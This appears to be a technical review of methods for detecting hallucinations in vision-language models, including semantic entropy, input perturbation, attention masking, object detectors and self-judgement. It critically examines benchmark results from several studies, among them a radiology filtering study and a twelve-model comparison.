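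The 80% figure probably overstates the role of visual confusion. Noise that hides the table also removes the context that makes a chair likely, so it can eliminate co-occurrence hallucinations too. In one example from Che and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated a baseball glove while attending to a baseball. A glove doesn't look much like a ball, but the two often appear together. They also note that descriptions became shorter as noise increased, so some objects may have vanished because the model wrote less.

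When the image is perturbed with mild noise, the table stays recognisable, so the chair is likely to stay in every description and get the same low uncertainty as a real object. Under heavy noise, an object that stays in the descriptions is suspicious, because the model is unlikely to be detecting it in the image. A program would then have to treat stability as a warning instead of a sign of confidence. But heavy noise also produces many errors. After only 100 steps, most of the invented objects were new.

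This may be why visual semantic entropy, which uses mild noise, was only modestly better than plain sampling for some of the images designed to mislead VLMs.

### Asking whether the object is there

A model may mention a chair in a caption because the preceding words make one likely, then answer "no" when asked "Is there a chair in the image?" *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* is based on this difference between captions and answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a dining table and a potted plant in a living room, but answered "no" when asked about each.

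The researchers checked 100 such answers by hand for each of two VLMs. For LLaVA-1.5, these percentages of its answers were right:

| Type of question | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

HalluScope found a much less favourable result for the same family of models, with LLaVA-1.5 correctly denying only 54.6% of the absent companions. The 94% isn't directly comparable, because it is the share of "no" answers that were right rather than the share of invented objects that the model denied. If 15% of the existence questions got a "no", then 14.1% of all the objects were invented and denied, and about 2.6% were invented and confirmed. The model would then have denied about 85% of the invented objects, which is still well above 54.6%.

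The choice of objects may explain the rest. HalluScope's questions target the most tempting absent object in each picture, while the hand-checked questions came from the models' own captions. The hand check was also small, with 100 questions divided among three types. Direct questions therefore seem useful for ordinary captions, but they are least reliable for the objects that sampling is most likely to miss.

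The models do worse when a question presupposes an object that is not in the image, like the earlier question about the colour of an absent lamp. The last column of the HalluScope table shows that LLaVA-1.5 rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of cases, and the best model in 64.8%.

When a direct question is used to check a claim in a caption, the score should be the share of "no" answers, because ten "no" answers contradict the caption but have an entropy of zero. If the claim is wrong and the model answers "yes" all ten times, the question does not reveal the error.

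### Altering the input so that the answer should change

Image perturbation checks whether an answer stays the same when it should. Bhattacharya and colleagues added a check for whether the answer changes when it should. If a model says "yes" to "Is the cat to the left of the car?", it should say "no" when "left" becomes "right". A model that says "yes" to both is not using the picture properly, even if its answers are consistent.

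Their method, FESTA, uses two groups of altered inputs. One keeps the correct answer the same, through mild image changes and rephrased questions. The other reverses it, usually by changing the spatial relation in the question. Let $q_E$ be the share of answers in the first group that match the original answer, and $q_C$ the share in the second group that still match it. The score is

$$U = -\log q_E - \log(1-q_C)$$

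Suppose a model answers "yes" to every input in the first group, so $q_E = 1$. If it always switches to "no" when the relation is reversed, the score is 0. If it still says "yes" eight times out of ten, the score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The entropy of the answers to the original question is zero in both cases.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five VLMs on 143 questions from BLINK and 100 from VSR, two benchmarks of spatial questions. They compared FESTA with the entropy of sampled answers, which equals semantic entropy when the options are fixed and differ in meaning. The AUROC values were:

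| VLM | BLINK, entropy | BLINK, FESTA | VSR, entropy | VSR, FESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Pixtral | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

These large gains seem to come from comparing each answer with the expected one, because replacing this comparison with ordinary entropy lowered the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68 on BLINK and from 0.88 to 0.54 on VSR. The full method needs 112 altered inputs per question, but with eight, every BLINK result was within 0.02 of the value in the table. The test sets are small, and Qwen2.5-VL was right on 95% of the VSR questions, so its AUROC there depends on about five wrong answers.

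A model can also pass the test with wrong answers. If it always confuses left with right, it answers the original question incorrectly, but its answer still changes when the relation is reversed, as it should.

The method is hard to extend to co-occurrence because "Is there a chair?" has no natural opposite. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided words such as "not" in their reversed questions because models handle negation badly. The program could change the picture instead of the question. In a small test on 20 left-or-right questions, flipping the image gave a mean AUROC of 0.82 over three VLMs, compared with 0.72 for changing the text. However, LLaVA-1.6 did worse with flipped images.

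The equivalent test for the table without chairs would be to paint out the table and ask again. The answer should still mention a chair if one is really there, but not if the model inferred it from the table. This requires an image editor and a good guess about which object caused the error, and none of these studies tried it.

### Blank and masked images

A simpler comparison is to replace the picture with a blank one. If the answer stays the same, the model may have based it on the question alone, but the answer can still be correct. The same is true of the noisy copies in vision-amplified semantic entropy.

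A blank image is also a poor test for errors caused by co-occurrence, such as reporting a chair that isn't there because the image shows a table. The blank image contains no table, so the model has no particular reason to report a chair. The false chair therefore appears with the real image and disappears with the blank one, as a real chair would.

Che and colleagues' comparison of caption methods gives little reason to expect that contrast with a degraded image removes most invented objects, though the evidence is indirect. They tested visual contrastive decoding, which compares the token probabilities for the original image with those for a noisy copy and favours tokens that the original makes more likely. With this method, 49.2% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, compared with 49.6% with ordinary decoding. The share was 32.8% with both methods for LLaVA-NeXT, and for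 Shikra it rose from 55.8% with ordinary decoding to 56.4% with the contrastive method. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the contrastive method drew tokens at random while ordinary decoding always took the most likely one.

Masking only part of the image worked better. EAZY, a method by Che and colleagues, uses the model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each visual token when it writes a word. EAZY finds the five tokens with the highest scores for an object word, replaces them with zeros and generates the description again. If the new description no longer mentions the object, EAZY labels the object as invented.

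Removing a few visual tokens makes invented objects disappear more often than real ones, because a real object usually spans enough tokens to remain recognizable without them, while an invented one often depends on a handful. In a picture of a fruit stand, removing three tokens made imaginary apples and oranges disappear and the real kiwis appear. With eight tokens removed per object, about 80% of the invented objects disappeared, compared with about 10% of the real ones.

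On the 200 test images, EAZY classified 78.8% of LLaVA-1.5's objects correctly, compared with 50.6% for token uncertainty. Accuracy was lower for LLaVA-NeXT (71.9%) and Shikra (69.0%). The method tends to fail on small objects and those at the edge of the picture, because zeroing out a few image tokens can hide them completely. It also needs the model's attention scores, so it can't check a commercial VLM that returns only text.

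### A second model or an object detector

Asking a different VLM helps only if the two models make different mistakes. All five models in HalluScope did worse on absent companions, although they come from several developers, which suggests that they learned similar associations. On the COCO-label set, InternVL3.5 wrongly confirmed 35.1% of companions and Qwen2.5-VL 18.5%. Both would be wrong on 6.5% of the pictures if their errors were independent, and on 18.5% if InternVL3.5 also got every picture wrong that Qwen2.5-VL did. The published results don't show how far the errors overlap. A judge that sees the image can also share the answering model's mistake.

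An object detector is a more independent check because it has to find a region of the picture that matches the name. HalluScope's own labelling procedure shows how this could work:

1. A grounding model, which searches an image for a named object, receives the name and returns a confidence score.
2. If it finds no matching region, the program labels the object absent.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the program labels it present.
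4. If the score is lower, the program asks a VLM.

The last step brings back the original problem for uncertain cases, which may well include the tempting ones. Detectors also make such errors. In the baseball picture, the detector that proposed candidate objects listed the absent cap, and the verification steps had to remove it. Detectors mainly check whether objects exist, so they can't confirm most claims about actions or relations.

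A program has to check even the claims that look certain, whichever method it uses. Checking only claims with low support would save computation, but it would miss errors that appear in every sample.

### Do these detectors measure correctness?

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that common hallucination detectors detect consistency, not correctness. They tested 16 text-only language models on multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts, such as by shuffling the options. On a question about treating a pregnant woman, Llama3-8B changed its wrong answer when the order of the options changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. An accuracy test counts both errors the same way, but only Llama3-8B's error can show up as disagreement between answers.

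Ganesh and colleagues called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen prompts gave the same choice at least 80% of the time. They computed four detection scores, including entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT. They averaged each score separately for correct and incorrect answers, and for consistent and inconsistent ones, and used a statistical test across the 16 models to check whether the averages differed reliably.

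On the three main benchmarks, the average scores for consistent and inconsistent answers differed at the 5% level in 11 of 12 tests, compared with 6 of 12 for correct and incorrect answers. None of the four scores reliably separated correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Such misconceptions resemble co-occurrence hallucinations in that the training data makes the wrong answer likely.

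The argument is right that these scores measure agreement among a model's own answers, with no outside check on the facts. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the scores carry no information about correctness. Half of the tests found a reliable difference, and two of the TruthfulQA results narrowly missed the threshold, at 0.063 and 0.065. Comparing averages also discards information about individual answers, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may predict more than their test shows. They didn't test free-form answers, images or the newest detectors.

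Consistency and correctness are linked to the extent that errors vary. Suppose a share *r* of wrong answers has the same distribution of scores as correct answers, and the detector ranks the other errors with an AUROC of *A*. The overall AUROC is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5\,r + (1-r)A$$

With *r* = 0.4 and *A* = 0.95, the result is 0.77. A detector can therefore look useful overall even if it cannot identify 40% of the errors.

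Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, provide some evidence on how often models that answer wrongly also give the correct answer substantial probability. They measured the probability that text-only models gave to the first tokens of the correct answer's accepted names. Across nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, this probability was at least 0.2 for between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. If the correct answer itself has a probability of 0.2, at least one of ten samples will contain it 89% of the time.

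That calculation is too optimistic for most of these cases. In about 80% of them, the model gave an acceptable first token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" therefore overstates the probability of the correct name. In the remaining cases, the first token was already wrong. The average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 at every size in the base versions, which had no instruction tuning. Even at an average of 0.57, samples can still often disagree.

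The results of Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the argument is stronger for some VLMs than for others. On the BLINK questions, agreement predicted correctness well for Qwen2.5-VL but was almost useless for Gemma-3.

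## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

A threshold from a published experiment may fail on a different model or a different kind of question, because agreement predicts correctness better for some VLMs than for others. Choosing a threshold requires a set of questions with known answers, and testing it requires a second such set, because a threshold usually looks better on the questions used to choose it.

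### From a score to a decision

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images and questions like those the system will receive, with reference answers.
2. Run the VLM, compute the score for each question, and have people mark each delivered answer as right or wrong.
3. Divide the questions into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all questions about one image in the same set.
4. On the calibration set, find the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit.
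5. Apply this threshold unchanged to the test set, and report both coverage and the accuracy of the accepted answers.

Suppose a VLM answers 200 test questions and gets 120 right. These invented results show what different thresholds might do:

| Highest entropy accepted | Answers accepted | Of these, right | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 120 | 60% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 75% |
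| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 10% |

The last row has the highest accuracy, 95%, but at that threshold the system declines 180 questions, including 101 that the VLM had answered correctly. That accuracy is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%.

Coverage needs a yardstick too, because it depends on how good the VLM is. If *a* is the VLM's accuracy and *r* the highest acceptable error rate, a perfect ranking would accept every right answer and then add wrong ones until it reached the limit. Its coverage would be

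$$\text{coverage}_{\max} = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{1-r}\right)$$

With *a* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, this is 75%, compared with 50% in the table. A VLM that is right more than 80% of the time meets a 20% error limit without a detector.

### Discrete semantic entropy on radiology questions

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold on two commercial VLMs, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *European Radiology* after a 2025 preprint. It used 500 questions from the VQA-Med 2019 benchmark and 206 clinical images for which the VLMs had to give a diagnosis.

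Each VLM answered every question once at temperature 0.1 and 15 times at temperature 1.0. The same VLM then judged which of the 15 answers entailed each other. A trained medical student checked whether the low-temperature answers were right, and radiologists decided the uncertain cases.

The researchers computed entropy with base-10 logarithms, so the entropy of 15 answers is at most 1.18. They set thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, about a half and a quarter of this maximum, rather than tuning them on the labels. In nats, the thresholds are 1.38 and 0.69.

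Even the lower threshold, 0.3, allows a lot of disagreement. If 15 answers split nine to six, the entropy is 0.292 and the program accepts the question. The entropy of an eight-to-seven split exceeds 0.3 by less than 0.0001. A program that applied the 0.3 threshold to entropy in nats would be much stricter, accepting at most one differing answer out of 15.

The results for all 706 questions were:

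| VLM | Accuracy without filter | Kept at 0.6 | Accuracy | Kept at 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 499 (71%) | 65.9% | 334 (47%) | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 626 (89%) | 60.4% | 499 (71%) | 68.3% |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. The paper gives GPT-4.1's accuracy at 0.3 as 63.8%, but the reported gain of 13.5 percentage points and the separate results for the two datasets both imply 68.3%. It gives GPT-4o's accuracy at 0.6 as 62.9%, but the reported gain and the separate results imply 65.9%.

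At the 0.3 threshold, GPT-4o looks more reliable than GPT-4.1, but it also declines many more questions. The comparison is fairer when each model answers the same number of questions. Each keeps 499 at one of the thresholds, where GPT-4.1 was right 68.3% of the time and GPT-4o 65.9%. The same threshold therefore affects two models from the same company differently, and Wienholt and colleagues advise calibrating it for each model.

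### What the filter removed

At 0.3, the filter removed 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers and 110 of its 365 right ones. For GPT-4.1, it removed 161 of 319 wrong answers and 46 of 387 right ones. The filter affected the various types of question very differently:

| Type of question | Asked | GPT-4o accuracy | Kept | Accuracy of kept | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Kept | Accuracy of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
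| Type of scan | 125 | 81.6% | 114 | 84.2% | 83.2% | 115 | 85.2% |
| Imaging plane | 125 | 71.2% | 105 | 79.0% | 76.0% | 117 | 77.8% |
| Organ | 125 | 69.6% | 75 | 77.3% | 80.8% | 110 | 83.6% |
| Abnormality | 125 | 13.6% | 11 | 36.4% | 12.8% | 31 | 9.7% |
| Diagnosis (clinical images) | 206 | 34.0% | 29 | 48.3% | 34.5% | 126 | 45.2% |

The filter removed 372 questions for GPT-4o, and 291 of them were about abnormalities or diagnoses. If the filter had kept the same number of questions of each type but picked them at random, GPT-4o's accuracy would have risen from 51.7% to about 69%. So about 18 of the 24.6 points gained came from keeping a larger share of questions of the easy types, and the other 7 came from keeping the better answers within each type.

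A program can get much of that benefit without sampling by declining every question about an abnormality or a diagnosis. It would then answer 375 questions, of which GPT-4o would get 74.1% right and GPT-4.1 would get 80.0% right. This rule uses hindsight, and it excludes the questions where a radiologist might most want help. It is still a useful baseline, because a detector that only recognises hard types of question adds little to it.

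The filter was not reliable on the hard questions either. It kept 40 of GPT-4o's abnormality and diagnosis answers, and 22 of them were wrong. It kept 31 of GPT-4.1's abnormality answers, and 28 of them were wrong, a lower accuracy than without the filter. In many of these cases, the VLM probably repeated the same wrong answer in most samples. The paper shows one such error, in which GPT-4o called a scan a "noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero.

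*PROVE* (2026), a paper on another detector for medical images, makes the related criticism that sampling methods treat every question the same way, although different questions need different visual evidence. It proposes choosing the checking procedure based on the question.

Wienholt and colleagues regard their study as a proof of concept and don't consider these VLMs suitable for diagnosis without a radiologist. In the preprint, they also call the results a best case, because people had selected the most informative slice from each three-dimensional scan. They leave open whether users would trust the remaining answers too much.

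According to the preprint, each question costs about $0.72 with GPT-4o, of which $0.11 is for the answers and $0.61 is for the entailment checks. Fifteen answers require up to 210 checks. If all the calls in each stage run in parallel, the procedure takes about six seconds.

### Twelve open models on five benchmarks

The September 2026 comparison by Seifi and colleagues covers many more models and methods. They tested two generations each of the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, in sizes from 2 to 72 billion parameters. MM-Vet appears twice, with short and with long answers:

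| Test set | Questions | Kind of answer | Average accuracy | Average clusters in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | Multiple choice | 84.9% | 1.42 |
| MMMU | 825 | Multiple choice | 45.8% | 2.28 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | Short, free-form | 55.4% | 5.62 |
| FSVQA200 | 200 | One sentence | 68.7% | 5.24 |
| MM-Vet Long | 218 | Several sentences | 54.6% | 5.48 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | Several sentences | 56.6% | 5.35 |

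They tested semantic entropy, kernel language entropy (which gives partial credit for related meanings), and several scores that need less computation. One is the highest next-token entropy in a second answer, sampled at temperature 1. Another is the probability the VLM assigns to "false" when the program shows it the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false.

This table gives the AUROC and the coverage at an error rate of 20%, averaged over the twelve models:

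| Score | VLM runs | AUROC, short | AUROC, sentence | AUROC, long | Coverage, short | Coverage, sentence | Coverage, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Own judgement | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

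The run counts leave out the sampling methods' calls to the entailment judge.

Seifi and colleagues report that a perfect ranking would reach a coverage of 0.78 for short answers, 0.86 for sentences and 0.70 for long answers. No score came close to these values, and they conclude that none of the scores is ready for safe deployment, even with this loose limit on errors.

The short-answer averages combine very different scores. Semantic entropy's average of 0.47 comes from about 0.94 on ScienceQA, 0.10 on MMMU and 0.37 on MM-Vet. Most of the models exceed 80% accuracy on ScienceQA, so they could have answered every question there without a detector. A 5% error rate would test the detector better on such an easy benchmark.

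### Self-judgement improves with size

On long answers, kernel language entropy did better than the model's own judgement except with the largest VLMs. Their respective AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.69 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.74 and 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion, and 0.72 and 0.76 at 26 to 72 billion. In the largest group, the model's own judgement also had higher coverage than kernel language entropy (0.53 against 0.48). It outperformed every sampling method in that group and used two runs of the VLM instead of eleven.

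The exact crossover point is uncertain because there are only four large models and the long-answer sets have 278 questions in total. But the trend also appears across all the benchmarks. The AUROC of self-judgement rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while that of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75.

Self-judgement can also flag an error that every sample repeats, because it doesn't depend on variation between answers. In one published example, Qwen3-VL-32B chose the wrong option when asked whether a door was made of wool or metal. Its samples agreed, so semantic entropy was zero, but when judging that answer, the model assigned it a near-zero probability of being true. The researchers selected the example to illustrate a failure of token entropy, so it doesn't show how often self-judgement catches repeated errors.

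Prompting the VLM for its confidence as a percentage worked much worse. In 80.7% of the replies that contained a usable number, that number was the maximum, whether or not the answer was right.

### One threshold for all questions

Seifi and colleagues also chose a single threshold for each model and score, using up to 60 questions from each benchmark. They then measured how often the program made the right decision with that threshold, either by flagging a wrong answer or by accepting a right one. Accuracy averaged 67.0% over all the test sets for semantic entropy and 70.2% for kernel language entropy.

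The shared threshold worked badly on MMMU, where only about half of semantic entropy's decisions were right despite an AUROC of 0.68. Flagging every answer would have been more accurate, since 54% of the answers were wrong. Multiple-choice samples tend to have low entropy, so a threshold chosen largely on other kinds of answers probably accepts too many multiple-choice answers.

They got better results by choosing the score and threshold based on the length of the delivered answer. Their program uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and the model's own judgement for longer ones, which takes two runs of the VLM. It had an average AUROC of 0.74 and a coverage of 0.48, compared with 0.74 and 0.46 for kernel language entropy.

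In a third run, the program asked the VLM to reply "unknown" if it couldn't answer confidently, and flagged every question that got this reply. The AUROC rose to 0.79, but coverage stayed at 0.48. Most of the newly flagged errors were probably already above the threshold, so ranking them higher didn't let the program accept more answers. A user who cares about coverage should therefore compare coverage instead of relying on AUROC.

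### Reading the score as a probability

A good ranking is enough to set a threshold, but a user may also want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong. Lau and colleagues therefore test whether the score ranks wrong answers above right ones and whether the error rate rises in proportion to the score. With a labelled set, a program can divide the scores into bins and report each bin's error rate as the probability that an answer in that bin is wrong.

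Seifi and colleagues did this with eight bins. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed error rates by 11 to 13 percentage points on average, no better than predicting the same error rate for every question. They did better on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Semantic entropy scored 0.204 and kernel language entropy 0.192, compared with 0.233 for a constant prediction. The scores therefore contain information about individual answers, but a displayed "20% chance of error" could be far off on a new type of question.

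### When sampling is worth its cost

For multiple-choice questions, token entropy is the better choice if the program can read the VLM's probabilities. It matched semantic entropy on ScienceQA, with an AUROC of 0.79 for both, and did better on MMMU, with 0.72 compared with 0.68. Sampling is more useful for short free-form answers. On MM-Vet, the sampling-based kernel language entropy reached 0.81, compared with 0.74 for token entropy.

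For answers of about a sentence, having the model judge its own answer worked best on average and takes only one extra run. For long answers, sampling is worth considering with small VLMs, but self-judgement works at least as well with large ones. When Seifi and colleagues asked for long rather than short answers to the same MM-Vet questions, the AUROC of self-judgement rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and that of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57. Semantic entropy barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72, so it is a reasonable choice for a system whose answers vary widely in length, although it still needs separate thresholds.

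If the VLM returns only text, token entropy and this form of self-judgement are unavailable. Sampling is then the best-supported text-only method in this comparison. A possibility that takes less computation is to ask the true-or-false question several times and count the replies, but Seifi and colleagues left such substitutes for later work.

The extra computation also matters less if few questions need sampling. A program could first run a check that takes little computation, and sample only when the check's score falls near the threshold. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, so it would need its own calibration.

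### Separate tests for separate failures

A useful test includes at least short answers, long answers, and images chosen to provoke repeated errors, with separate results for each. Suppose a detector accepts 800 of 900 ordinary answers, of which 760 are right, and 80 of 100 answers about misleading images, of which 32 are right. Across both sets, 90% of the accepted answers are right, but 60% of the accepted answers about misleading images are wrong.

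For short answers, the test should compare sampling with token entropy and with a simple rule based on question type, as in the radiology example. It should also include a run without the images. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, the VLM Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.3% of 327 image-based questions correctly with the images and 74.3% without them. On a test like this, samples may agree because the text reveals the answer, so their agreement is little evidence of how well the VLM interprets images.

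For long answers, people should label individual claims instead of whole answers. The test results can then include the share of wrong claims the detector removes and the share of right claims it keeps, alongside any score for the whole answer.

The questions about misleading images should include pairs like those in HalluScope, which contrast an absent object that usually appears alongside something in the image with an unrelated absent object. The threshold should be set on ordinary questions, since a deployed system won't have labels showing which images are misleading. The most informative results are the share of wrong answers that the detector accepts and the share of wrong answers on which all samples agree. No entropy threshold can reject these unanimous wrong answers without also rejecting every unanimous right answer.

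### How far to trust the published results

Most of the large comparisons use a language model to label answers, as Seifi and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Random labelling mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5, and the effect is largest when the VLM is accurate. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.80, 5% of the VLM's answers are incorrect, and the labeller makes mistakes on 5% of answers. About half of the answers labelled incorrect are then actually correct, and the measured AUROC is about 0.65.

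Labelling mistakes that aren't random can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the reference answer is "mug" and the VLM says "cup", which is also acceptable. If the labelling model rejects "cup" and the entailment judge puts "mug" and "cup" in separate clusters, the question gets a high entropy and a "wrong" label. The test then counts this as a detected error, although the VLM made none. People could check a random sample of the labels, including answers labelled right, to estimate both problems.

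All the sampling methods in the twelve-model comparison use the same entailment judge, so its mistakes affect all of them. A different judge might change how sampling compares with the methods that need no judge.

The coverage figures are somewhat optimistic because Seifi and colleagues chose each threshold on the same labels they used to measure coverage. This matters most on small test sets. If a VLM gets 45 of 60 questions right and the detector's scores are random, there is at least a 38% chance that some threshold will accept a third or more of the questions with no more than 20% errors. The researchers chose the shared thresholds for decision accuracy on a separate calibration draw but evaluated them on the full test sets. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so they seem to have used all of them for calibration too.

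LLaVA-Bench is also too small for precise comparisons. For one VLM with average accuracy, a measured AUROC of 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.13. The published averages vary by no more than 0.01 between random seeds, but changing the seed only changes the sampled answers, so this variation doesn't show how much the results would change with different questions.

The evidence also comes mostly from models that are no longer the strongest. The radiology study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Seifi and colleagues tested only open models. The five VLMs that Ta and colleagues tested in June 2026 have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Non-exhaustive searches found no test of semantic entropy on images with the strongest commercial models of 2026.

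Such a test would need many questions, because accurate models make few errors to detect. On the Japanese board questions, Gemini 3 Pro made 48 errors in 327 answers. With so few errors, a measured AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, which is larger than the difference between most of the methods compared here.
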